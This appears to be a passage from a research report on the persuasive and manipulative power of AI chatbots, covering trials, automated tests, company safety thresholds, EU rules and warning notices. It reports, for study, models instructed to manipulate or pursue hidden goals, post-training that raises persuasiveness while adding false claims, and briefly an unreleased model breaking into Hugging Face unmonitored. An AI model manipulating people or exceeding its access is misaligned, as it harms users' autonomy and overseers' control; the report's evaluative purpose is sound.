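The limits also reduced the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasive effect between AI and human persuaders.

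This is good evidence that the AI wins by supplying more material, but it doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuade, because the researchers never varied the number of claims alone. The speed limit changed the length, pace and number of claims together. The researchers suggest that each claim may add a little, that a long list may be more likely to include the one argument a person cares about, or that people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

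**Donations.** The fourth experiment was the Save the Children comparison described earlier. Its 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and donors also gave more. The stakes were low, though, because people could give at most a £1 bonus.

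In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated the proposals, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's remaining 1.5-point lead was statistically significant. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on giving about four and a half months after the donation experiment.

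The lasting effect, though small, suggests that participants hadn't only told the researchers what they wanted to hear. But because it was small, the headline figure of 13 points applies only to opinion a few minutes after a conversation.

The experiments have other limits. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to discuss politics with a stranger, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few people would spend that long on an unsolicited text message. Noels and colleagues describe an estimate that chatbots persuade about as well per person as campaign videos but are harder to use at scale because of the cost of getting voters to talk to them.

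All the conversations were in text, so the results can't show how an AI voice compares with a canvasser at the door. The humans also had to type every message, because the researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text. A real campaigner could paste in prepared answers and might close part of the gap. Friends, doctors and others whom people already trust may also do better than these strangers did.

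### Training, prompts and accuracy

The AI's instructions in these experiments came from earlier experiments in 2025 by Hackenburg and colleagues, who compared eight persuasion strategies, 19 models and several kinds of training on 707 political issues. They also used an AI model to check 466,769 claims, and its accuracy scores agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

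The researchers were especially interested in post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. One of their methods used a reward model, a second AI trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked which one to send.

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
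|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model added to openly available models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Further training on persuasive conversations, same models | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, against a basic instruction to persuade | +2.3 | −16 for the newer GPT-4o, against all other instructions |

Hackenburg and colleagues reported that post-training increased the persuasive effect by up to 51% and instructions by up to 27%. With the basic instruction, the effect was 8.34 points, and with the one about facts and evidence, it was 10.60. Model size mattered less. Using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, less than half the difference between two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size.

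A developer that changes a model's post-training after testing it no longer knows how persuasive the model is. Companies tend to reserve their most thorough testing for new models, but in this case an update to an existing model increased its persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in computing would be expected to.

The reward model also raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. Llama then persuaded at least as well as the older GPT-4o. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer should therefore test a version tuned for persuasion, because others can do the same tuning afterwards.

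The newer GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. These false claims seem to be a by-product of producing many claims quickly, rather than the source of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive. Developers may therefore be able to improve accuracy without removing persuasive ability, and they have a reason to measure the two separately.

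Talking with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more than reading a 200-word message it had written. But Noels and colleagues list experiments in which static text worked just as well. A developer whose model will mostly write leaflets or emails should test those formats as well as conversation.

### Measuring manipulation separately

None of these trials shows whether a model persuades by fair means. Akbulut and colleagues addressed this problem by measuring ability (efficacy) and tendency (propensity) separately. Participants either had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, investments or food supplements, or read the one-sided cards. The model had a hidden goal in both AI groups but was instructed to manipulate in only one.

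Each participant could then act on their view, for example by signing a petition, donating part of a bonus or staking money on an investment plan. Because the researchers couldn't ethically cause real harm, they invented all the charities, funds and supplements, and told participants at the end that these were fictional.

The shares below come from the study's published counts and cover only people who initially opposed the side that the AI or the cards supported.

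| Topic | Changed sides after reading cards | After AI with a hidden goal | After AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Food supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy and investments, a conversation with the AI changed far more minds than the cards did, and instructing the AI to manipulate people made no significant difference to how many changed sides. On supplements, the AI did significantly better than the cards only when it was instructed to manipulate. A developer that tested only policy would conclude that manipulation adds nothing, which would be wrong for health.

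Even so, the health result doesn't show that people are harder to influence about health. The cards on supplements quoted invented reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive, which made the AI look weaker by comparison. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious. A version without that caution might be more persuasive.

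The pattern was similar for money. About 60% of people in the AI groups staked their extra bonus on their investment plan, against 52% of those who read the cards. On policy, more people in the AI groups than in the control group agreed to sign a petition, but the difference in how often they donated was not statistically significant. A change in opinion therefore can't be used to measure a change in behaviour, or vice versa.

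Results also varied by country, with India differing significantly from the US or the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less on policy and health but were more likely to commit to action or give money. A company that tests only in the US and the UK before releasing worldwide would have to guess how its model influences most of its users.

The propensity figures are less solid than the efficacy figures because another AI model counted the manipulative tactics. Its labels matched those of experts on about 95% of clear examples, but on a set of difficult ones they matched those of ordinary human raters only 57% of the time, and experts often disagreed with both. The rates that Akbulut and colleagues report, 30.3% and 8.8%, are therefore good evidence that instructing a model to manipulate makes it do so more, though the exact figures are unreliable.

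Some tactics may backfire. People changed their views less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. But these are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt because someone was already resisting.

In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, King (2026) notes that behaviour in a controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict real-world behaviour. The company released the materials so that others can repeat the studies, and it plans to extend the work to audio, video and models that take actions for users. Until it does, a good result for the text version is weak evidence of how a voice assistant built on the same model would perform.

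### Automated tests and what they miss

Trials with people are slow enough that developers have looked for substitutes. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published in February 2025 for a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, describes three:

- ChangeMyView compared the model's replies to a stated opinion with replies that humans had written. It shares its name with a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them.
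- MakeMePay put the model in a simulated game in which it tried to manipulate GPT-4o into donating money.
- MakeMeSay was a game in which the model tried to trick GPT-4o into saying a particular word.

In the two games GPT-4o played the victim, so a developer could run them overnight and repeat them after every change to the model being tested, whereas a trial with people takes days or weeks. But GPT-4o has no savings to lose and no opinions formed over a lifetime, so a model might persuade it with an odd phrase that no person would fall for, or fail to persuade it with an appeal that would work on a lonely pensioner. ChangeMyView used human arguments for comparison, but it measured the quality of an argument, which doesn't establish how many readers would change their minds.

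OpenAI rated deep research "Medium" for persuasion. It reasoned that the tool wrote impressive arguments but was slow, costly and had strict usage limits, so anyone planning a mass campaign would probably choose a cheaper and faster model. This reasoning was about distribution, which none of the three tests measured. OpenAI acknowledged the gap in the same document and said it was reconsidering its approach. It wrote that real-world risk also depends on how content is personalised, distributed at scale and presented to people over time. The influence operations it had detected often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance.

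Later research supports some of these concerns more than others. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising arguments with information such as a person's age, politics and reasons for their view. On average, these added only 0.4 points. Noels and colleagues report larger gains from personalisation in other studies, and suspect that researchers haven't yet found the best ways to do it. Repeated exposure remains largely untested. Even the 2026 trials measured only single conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave repeated ones to future work. Neither the games nor the trials tested anything close to a companion app that talks to someone every evening for a year.

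A newer substitute is the simulated user, an AI model instructed to act like a participant. Akbulut and colleagues ran their policy conversations with both simulated users and real people. When told to manipulate, the tested model used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of replies to simulated users, more than twice the rate with real people. When it had only a hidden goal, it used them in 22.3% of replies to simulated users. The simulation ranked the two conditions correctly but got the rates badly wrong. Noels and colleagues describe a worse failure, in which tests with simulated users predicted that personalised chatbots would make people behave in more environmentally friendly ways, but real participants showed no significant change.

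Simulated users are useful for finding out whether a change to a model has made it more manipulative. Developers can also use them to test tactics that would be unethical to try on people. But developers shouldn't use them to estimate how many people a model will persuade.

### What a release committee can learn

Suppose a committee has four weeks until a planned release. Automated tests can start on the first day and run again after every change to flag sudden jumps in persuasiveness at low cost. A trial could assign three groups of 1,000 people to talk to the new model, talk to its predecessor or have a neutral chat. Recruiting them would take about a week. The trial would measure the new model's total effect and detect differences of 2.5 points or more between the two models. Reviewers could check the same conversations for false claims and manipulative tactics, so the developer wouldn't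 need separate trials for those.

Four weeks is too short to find out how long the effects last. The developer can recontact participants a month later, while only selected customers have access, and use the results to help decide whether to release the model to everyone.

The committee should give high scores more weight than low ones. If a well-run trial finds a large effect, the model can clearly change minds. A small effect may mean that the model is harmless, but it may also mean that the testers wrote weak instructions, chose a topic on which the model is cautious or recruited too few participants. OpenAI described its own tests as a lower bound because better instructions or further training could bring out abilities that its testers hadn't seen. The company's rules should set out how scores translate into safeguards, but they will work badly if they treat a low score as proof of safety.

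Testing also creates a risk, because the transcripts that show which arguments changed people's minds are what someone needs to train a more persuasive model, as the reward model showed. The UK's AI Security Institute doesn't let researchers share such transcripts, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite both this risk and privacy as reasons. A committee should decide before the trial who may keep the transcripts and whether the company's training teams may use them.

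A model's total influence after release depends on how many people it reaches and how far it moves each of them, but a trial measures only the shift per person. A model that shifts a million people by one point causes more total change than one that shifts 1,000 people by 13 points. Reach depends on the price, the message limits and whether other companies can connect their software, all of which the developer sets. The committee should therefore ask for a forecast of reach alongside the trial results, and have someone compare it with actual use after release.

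## Rules that tie safeguards to persuasion results

Several AI companies have written down in advance what they will do if a model reaches a certain level of ability, so that trial results affect the release. Otherwise staff would have to argue about how to respond in the last week before a launch, when a high score is most unwelcome.

### How a threshold rule fixes the order

A threshold rule puts the steps of a release in sequence:

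1. The developer tests the model, ideally with its safeguards switched off, to learn what it can do in the wrong hands.
2. Staff compare the result with a capability threshold that the company set earlier.
3. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer adds safeguards.
4. Reviewers judge the residual risk.
5. The developer deploys the model only if the reviewers accept that risk.

A public warning has no place in this sequence unless the company adds one.

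The wording of the second step matters because trials are imprecise. Suppose the threshold is 13 points and a trial with 1,000 people per group gives 12. With the 20-point spread in ratings assumed earlier, the margin of error is about 1.8 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 10.2 to 13.8. A developer that adds extra safeguards only when a model scores 13 or more would release this one without them, but a developer that adds them unless the trial rules out an effect of 13 would not. OpenAI took the cautious approach with hacking in August 2026, when it announced it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra.

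A threshold also fails if staff misjudge which models need attention. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because it had underestimated what the model could do. Hugging Face could detect the break-in, but persuasion is less likely to be detected.

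### OpenAI's four levels of persuasion

In December 2023, OpenAI promised to track persuasion as one of four risks, along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined a model's persuasive ability by the kind of human persuasion it could produce at almost no cost.

| Level | The model persuades as well as | OpenAI's reasoning |
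|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little impact |
| Medium | Typical human writing, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Significant help to biased journalism, voter drives and ordinary scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | No human comparison: it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

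OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored Medium or below after safeguards, and could develop it further only if it scored High or below. Staff ran the same tests with and without safeguards, so OpenAI could still deploy a model that first scored High if safeguards lowered its score enough. Persuasion scores didn't delay the models that OpenAI rated Medium, including o3-mini and deep research, which both received that rating before safeguards.

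The levels left a large gap between a randomly chosen person, which is a modest standard, and a country-wide change agent, which is an extreme one that nobody knows how to test. Champion debaters fall somewhere in that gap. Medium was also a permissive limit, since OpenAI compared a Medium model to hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce" for politics, marketing or deception.

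OpenAI (2023) promised to repeat its tests as often as needed to catch significant changes, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. Computing power is a poor trigger for persuasion tests because post-training can affect persuasiveness more than scale does.

### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

OpenAI dropped its persuasion category in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced five criteria for tracked risks and stated that persuasion doesn't fit them. It didn't specify which criteria persuasion fails, so the last column of this table is an assessment based on the evidence in earlier sections.

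| Criterion | Meaning | Does persuasion meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | There is a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Arguably, through mass fraud or incitement, but the path is long |
| Measurable | Tests closely track the potential for severe harm | Partly: trials measure changes of opinion, not deaths or losses |
| Severe | Thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars | Only in extreme cases |
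| Net new | Nobody could do it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Probably, because expert-level conversations have become so cheap |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly remedy it | Sometimes: opinions drift back, but votes and payments don't |

On these criteria, OpenAI's decision is defensible, since nobody has documented an AI persuasion campaign that caused harm on this scale. But the severity standard alone doesn't explain the change. In 2023, OpenAI had already limited its framework to risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people, and it still included persuasion. The standard also misses some of the harm that concerned OpenAI at the time, such as a manipulated election, which could install the wrong government without killing anyone.

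OpenAI also argued that many risks from persuasion need society-wide solutions. It pointed to its work with C2PA, an industry group that develops labels showing where digital content came from, and to its support for related bills in Florida and California. These labels can help people check images and videos, but are much less useful to people exchanging typed messages with a stranger.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that persuasion needs a response from society but denied that this excuses OpenAI from acting. He pointed to OpenAI's Critical level, at which a model could persuade almost anyone to act against their interests. A society-wide response would be slow to stop such a model, and the 2025 framework gives OpenAI no reason to test for one before release. Fortune (2025) reported mixed reactions to the framework as a whole. Several experts praised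 its clearer categories and its attention to new threats such as models that copy themselves, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, raised concerns.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would instead address persuasion through the Model Spec (its description of how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures may well reduce harm, but none of them ties a release to a persuasion score, so a high score no longer requires OpenAI to act before it deploys a model.

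In 2023, OpenAI counted tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) under persuasion. In 2025, it put deception under "Undermining Safeguards" and mentioned social engineering under "Long-range Autonomy". Both are research categories, for which OpenAI sets no thresholds. These categories affect the required safeguards only if a model has already reached High or Critical in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

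### No sign of a return in 2026

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework again. Constantin calls this a rewrite, while Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* more cautiously describes a plan to "evolve" the document. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability as reasons for the change, which have little to do with persuasion.

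When OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September, it still linked to the April 2025 update. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, presents alignment, isolated test environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring as its main ways to manage risk. There is no sign that persuasion has returned as a tracked category.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi reports that OpenAI also rebuilt its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and supporting human agency. Both count against manipulation. But thezvi found the new version similar to the old one in practice, and a model could follow it perfectly while changing many people's minds with honest arguments. The Model Spec deals with a model's tendency to manipulate, not the ability to persuade that the 2023 levels covered.

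A tracked category also gives staff a definite finding to announce, such as Astra's possible Critical rating for hacking. OpenAI's framework did not require the company to announce that before release, but staff have no equivalent finding to report for persuasion because the framework has no persuasion level.

### Google's exploratory level

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, published that April, sets a threshold for manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts that Google has identified, and if the change is reasonably likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage. The framework doesn't give a number of points or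 list the contexts.

Google is right to include behaviour as well as beliefs, because people can change their opinion without acting on it. A high score in a trial that measures only attitudes therefore can't establish that a model has reached this level.

**Alert thresholds.** Google tests each new frontier model before its first external deployment. It sets an alert threshold slightly below the main level, in case a model reaches the main level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses the alert threshold, staff consult experts, estimate how close the model is to the main level and prepare a response. They may also move the alert threshold if the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the main level. Moving it is reasonable when it was first set too low, but without a published number, outsiders can't tell whether Google is correcting the rule or relaxing it.

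Later versions of a model need a full assessment only if they are meaningfully more capable and the change could undermine Google's earlier case for accepting the risk. Google checks for such changes after each round of post-training, which is the right time to check for changes in persuasiveness. But it relies on signs such as model size and scores on general benchmarks, and neither would necessarily reveal an update that made a chatbot several points more persuasive.

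When a model reaches the manipulation level, Google adds safeguards such as further safety training, monitoring and user identity checks. Staff then write a safety case, which sets out why the remaining risk is acceptable so that others can assess the argument. The responsible internal body must approve it before external deployment. Google doesn't require this process for internal use, which leaves its own staff exposed.

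Google may skip the full assessment for low-risk deployments, such as a release to a small number of trusted testers, if the same body accepts the risk. A small trial can help a developer find problems early, but the number of testers is a poor guide to how many people a persuasive model will reach. One trusted campaign firm could connect the model to software that texts 100,000 voters, so an exception based on scale should depend on how many people receive the messages.

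If a rival's public model is equally capable and has weak safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. This can be correct for a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, the company with the weakest safeguards sets the standard for all of them. OpenAI has a similar allowance for the risks it still tracks, with stricter conditions. It must confirm that the rival's model has been released, find no meaningful increase in overall risk, announce publicly that it is using the allowance, and remain more protective than the rival.

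For models that reach its manipulation threshold, Google recommends security level 2+, which is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced criminals from stealing the weights. It recommends the same level for its cyber and weapons thresholds, and stronger protection for models that greatly accelerate AI research. Google doesn't recommend stronger protection for manipulation because it says the harm would develop slowly and "social defenses" against large-scale misuse are viable.

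Those defences would presumably include a more sceptical public and banks that check unusual payments. Both need to know about the danger, but Google doesn't commit to telling them. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google aims to share relevant information with governments and may also inform other organisations. A model whose safeguards Google considers adequate wouldn't meet that condition, however persuasive it was. If someone stole its weights, they could remove the safeguards, and the public would have had no time to prepare.

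### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research, but none for persuasion. In the October 2024 version, the company acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but said it didn't yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it. That position was more understandable before the large trials of 2025 and 2026. Researchers can now measure persuasion well, although they still can't say at what score it would lead to serious harm.

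Meta's thresholds have centred on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI says Meta's framework partly inspired its own five criteria, which may help explain why both companies leave persuasion out.

xAI comes slightly closer. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 limits how often a model may lie on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. The limit is generous, at just under half of the answers, and covers only honesty. A model that persuaded people with accurate claims would pass easily.

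All three companies' terms restrict manipulative uses of their products. Those restrictions apply to customers' conduct and don't make a release depend on a test result.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Its safety chapter lists harmful manipulation among the four risks that signatories must always assess, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

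The code covers the use of persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers. Each company defines its own risk levels and decides whether the risk is acceptable, and the code doesn't set a score.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and xAI has signed the safety chapter. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have to assess manipulation for the European market even though their own frameworks have no threshold for it. Meta refused to sign and must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

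**Reports to the AI Office.** A signatory must give the European Commission's AI Office a report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report describes the model, its risk assessment, its safeguards and the reasons for releasing it. The signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it sends an interim version at once and the AI Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the model before release, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models and fine companies.

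The public may see less because signatories publish a summary of the report only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out commercially sensitive details.

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Neither ban depends on how persuasive a model is, so a romance scam could be illegal even if the chatbot running it is weak, and a chatbot that honestly changed a million people's minds would not break the law.

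**Transparency.** Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect. Under a 2026 amendment, providers of systems that were already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to add these marks. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

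The Act also classes AI systems intended to influence elections or people's votes as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. The 2026 amendment postponed those duties to 2 December 2027. Until then, an AI agent could text voters in European elections without meeting those duties, although people would have to know that it was an AI.

### One model under each rule

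Suppose that in a randomised trial, a developer's new model shifts people's attitudes 14 points more than a neutral chat does, while expert humans shift them eight points more. The difference between the model and the experts is too large to be due to chance. The table shows what would follow under each rule.

| Rule | Does the score trigger it? | What the developer must do | Public warning required? |
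|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | It exceeds the human standard for Medium, but High has no clear test | If reviewers choose High, bring the score down to Medium before deployment | No |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No, persuasion has no threshold | Nothing specific to persuasion | No |
| Google, version 3.1 | Possibly the alert threshold; the main level also needs changed behaviour and severe harm | At the main level, add safeguards and write a safety case | No, though Google aims to inform governments in some cases |
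| Anthropic, Meta and xAI | No | Nothing specific to persuasion | No |
| EU code of practice | It is evidence in an assessment that signatories must do anyway | Judge and reduce the risk; report to the AI Office | No, but sometimes a published summary |
| EU ban on manipulation | No | Keep banned techniques out of the system | No |
| EU transparency duties | No, they apply at any score | Tell people that they are talking to an AI | No, and the notice needn't mention persuasion |

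OpenAI's 2023 rule would have been the strictest if reviewers had chosen High, because safeguards would then have had to cut the model's effect by about two-thirds, from 14 points to about five. The lower figure comes from the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which random laypeople moved attitudes 4.7 points, a fair estimate for the "randomly chosen person" in the definition of Medium. The developer could hardly reduce the effect that much across the whole product without making the model worse at explaining things. It could train the model to refuse political persuasion, but would have to decide whether the score should also include topics on which the model still argued freely.

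Reviewers who wanted to release the model could have argued for Medium instead, on the grounds that a 14-point shift in a short conversation is far from changing a whole country and that expert debaters aren't country-wide change agents. Both readings are possible, so the decision would have depended more on the reviewers than on the trial.

Under Google's rule, the result depends heavily on what the new model is compared with. The model moves attitudes 14 points, six more than human experts. But the AI models in the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues moved them 12.9 points on average, about one point less than the new model, and several were already public. If reviewers decided that those public models had weak safeguards, they could call the additional risk low and accept lighter safeguards. The next developer could then use the 14-point model for comparison and release one that reaches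 15.

The EU code comes closest to requiring notice for such a model, but the notice goes to officials and may arrive on the day of release. In the timing model described earlier, this gives the public zero useful lead time. None of these rules requires a public warning, so a developer that wants to give people time to prepare has to issue one voluntarily.

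## What a warning does to the people who receive it

A developer can warn people by announcing well before release that its system is persuasive, showing them a notice just before they talk to it, labeling the text it writes, or training them to resist persuasion. Researchers have tested notices, labels and training, with very different results. Labels seem to have the least effect, although EU law now requires a version of them for chatbots.

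| Warning | Example | When people get it | How it should work |
|---|---|---|---|
| General announcement | A company statement that its new model can change minds | Weeks or months ahead, if at all | People remember it and are wary when the time comes |
| Forewarning | A notice that a chatbot has instructions to persuade | Just before the exchange | People look for weaknesses in the arguments |
| Label | The words "AI-generated" above a message | With the message | People discount a source they trust less |
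| Inoculation | A short video that demonstrates and explains a trick | As training, before any real attempt | People recognise the trick when they meet it |

A general announcement works only if people remember it. Forewarning means telling people that an attempt to persuade them is coming, so it depends little on memory. It works if people become more critical of a message once they recognise that someone wants to change their mind. A label shows that an AI wrote a message but not why, so it can reduce persuasion only if people think less of an AI's arguments than of a person's.

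Inoculation takes more effort than forewarning. According to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), the psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. The theory is that people who meet a weakened argument build up defences against a stronger one. *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (2026) divides an inoculation message into a threat and a refutation. The threat alerts people that someone will try to persuade them, and the refutation, which a forewarning lacks, gives them arguments or tools to resist.

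### Forewarning before chatbots

*Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined the results of forewarning experiments from the 1960s to the 1990s. In a typical experiment, researchers told participants that they would soon receive a message opposing their views, then delivered it within 15 minutes. Another group received the same message without warning. Across 17 studies, the warned participants ended up 0.38 standard deviations further from the message's position than the unwarned participants (margin of error 0.28 to 0.48). The warning did not block persuasion entirely, since warned participants still moved somewhat towards the message's position compared with people who had received neither a warning nor a message.

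Warnings seem to protect people by prompting them to think about the issue. Six experiments varied how much the topic mattered to participants, for example by telling students that their university would introduce a new exam soon or only years later. Forewarning had a large effect when the topic mattered (0.92 standard deviations) and none when it didn't (0.01). In three experiments, including two of those six, researchers distracted some people with an unrelated task between the warning and the message, and the protection disappeared. A warning may likewise fail to protect a user who dismisses it while doing something else. Wood and Quinn therefore suggest that a warning should tell people that someone will try to persuade them and also urge them to think carefully about the issue.

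A short delay doesn't necessarily weaken a forewarning. In three studies on topics that mattered to participants, those who waited two to ten minutes for the message resisted it more than those who got it at once, presumably because they used the time to prepare objections. An earlier review of 12 studies found that delay made no difference. Neither result applies to an announcement made months before release, because Wood and Quinn only included warnings given within 15 minutes of the message.

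Warnings had the opposite effect before the message arrived. In 20 studies that measured opinions at that point, warned participants had moved 0.37 standard deviations towards the position they expected to hear. Wood and Quinn argue that people who expect to lose an argument give way early so that they won't feel gullible later. The shift was 0.71 when participants expected to hear an expert, and close to zero when they expected someone like themselves. It was also larger when researchers said that the message had persuaded earlier audiences.

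This is awkward for a developer that warns people its model out-argues champion debaters. But the early agreement largely disappeared when researchers cancelled the message, and describing a message as highly persuasive did not reduce people's resistance once they had received it. A developer can therefore be honest about its test results, but it would do better to devote most of the notice to what the reader can do.

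Wood and Quinn also mention two experiments in which some participants learned about a persuasive message that they would not receive themselves. Their opinions didn't change significantly. The researchers didn't test whether these people resisted persuasion better later, so this is only weak evidence about public announcements, but it fits the idea that people respond to a warning mainly when they expect to be the target.

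### Notices shown before a chatbot conversation

Two research teams tested forewarnings about chatbot persuasion in 2026. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, by Orchinik and Rand, reports two experiments in which Americans stated their opinions and then had at least three exchanges with a chatbot that usually argued against those opinions. Some participants first read the general notice, which is only a few sentences long and also mentions that language models can sound confident without being accurate.

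Among 1,992 people who discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the notice reduced the shift towards the AI's position by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5, and the notice reduced the shift by 3.2 points, although the margin of error just included zero. The reduction was 3.5 points in a third group, who also learned which side the AI would take, but this was not significantly different from the effect of the general notice.

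Together, the warnings cut persuasion by 48% (margin of error 37% to 60%). In points, the average reduction was only about two. The two figures differ because the chatbot's effect varied widely between topics, and halving a small shift prevents little change. The paper has not yet been peer-reviewed.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found a larger reduction, measured in points. They assigned 1,500 British adults to talk to a chatbot presented as outreach from a campaign. Its instructions were to argue for a policy with facts and evidence and to hide its aim of persuading. The chatbot shifted attitudes by 12.6 points without any notice, and by 6.3 points when participants first read a card that quoted these instructions. The estimated shift was smaller with the card on all 60 policies in the study.

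People who read the card wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no notice and reported arguing against the chatbot more in their heads, so they hadn't simply stopped listening. The card's effect was 0.25 standard deviations, smaller than the average of 0.38 in the older experiments, though the studies differ too much for a close comparison.

The two teams' notices were quite different, yet both cut persuasion roughly in half. If a general notice works about as well as a specific one, a developer could show it in its own app without knowing what each customer has told the model to do. But nobody has compared a general notice with a card quoting the full instructions in the same experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also can't tell which part of their card reduced persuasion. People may have become suspicious simply because they read that the chatbot had been told to conceal its purpose.

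The card also hurt the campaign's reputation. Compared with people who saw only an AI label, people who read the card rated the chatbot five points colder on a 100-point scale, found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A health service that used a chatbot to promote vaccination would presumably risk the same reaction. This risk gives organisations a reason to describe their purpose vaguely. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures need to be binding and open to audit because they depend on what the organisation reports.

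Warnings look less effective in shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers told participants in advance that a chatbot would promote some products, and the chatbot marked those products as "Sponsored". This lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored product only slightly, to 55.5%. Shoppers may already expect a shop's assistant to sell them things, in which case they learned little from the notice. Many also have no strong preference among similar products, and in the older experiments forewarning hardly worked on topics that people didn't care about.

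In all these experiments, people read the notice once, just before they talked to the chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that a notice's effect may weaken as people get used to it. This is plausible, since many people click through cookie banners without reading them.

### Why labels do so little

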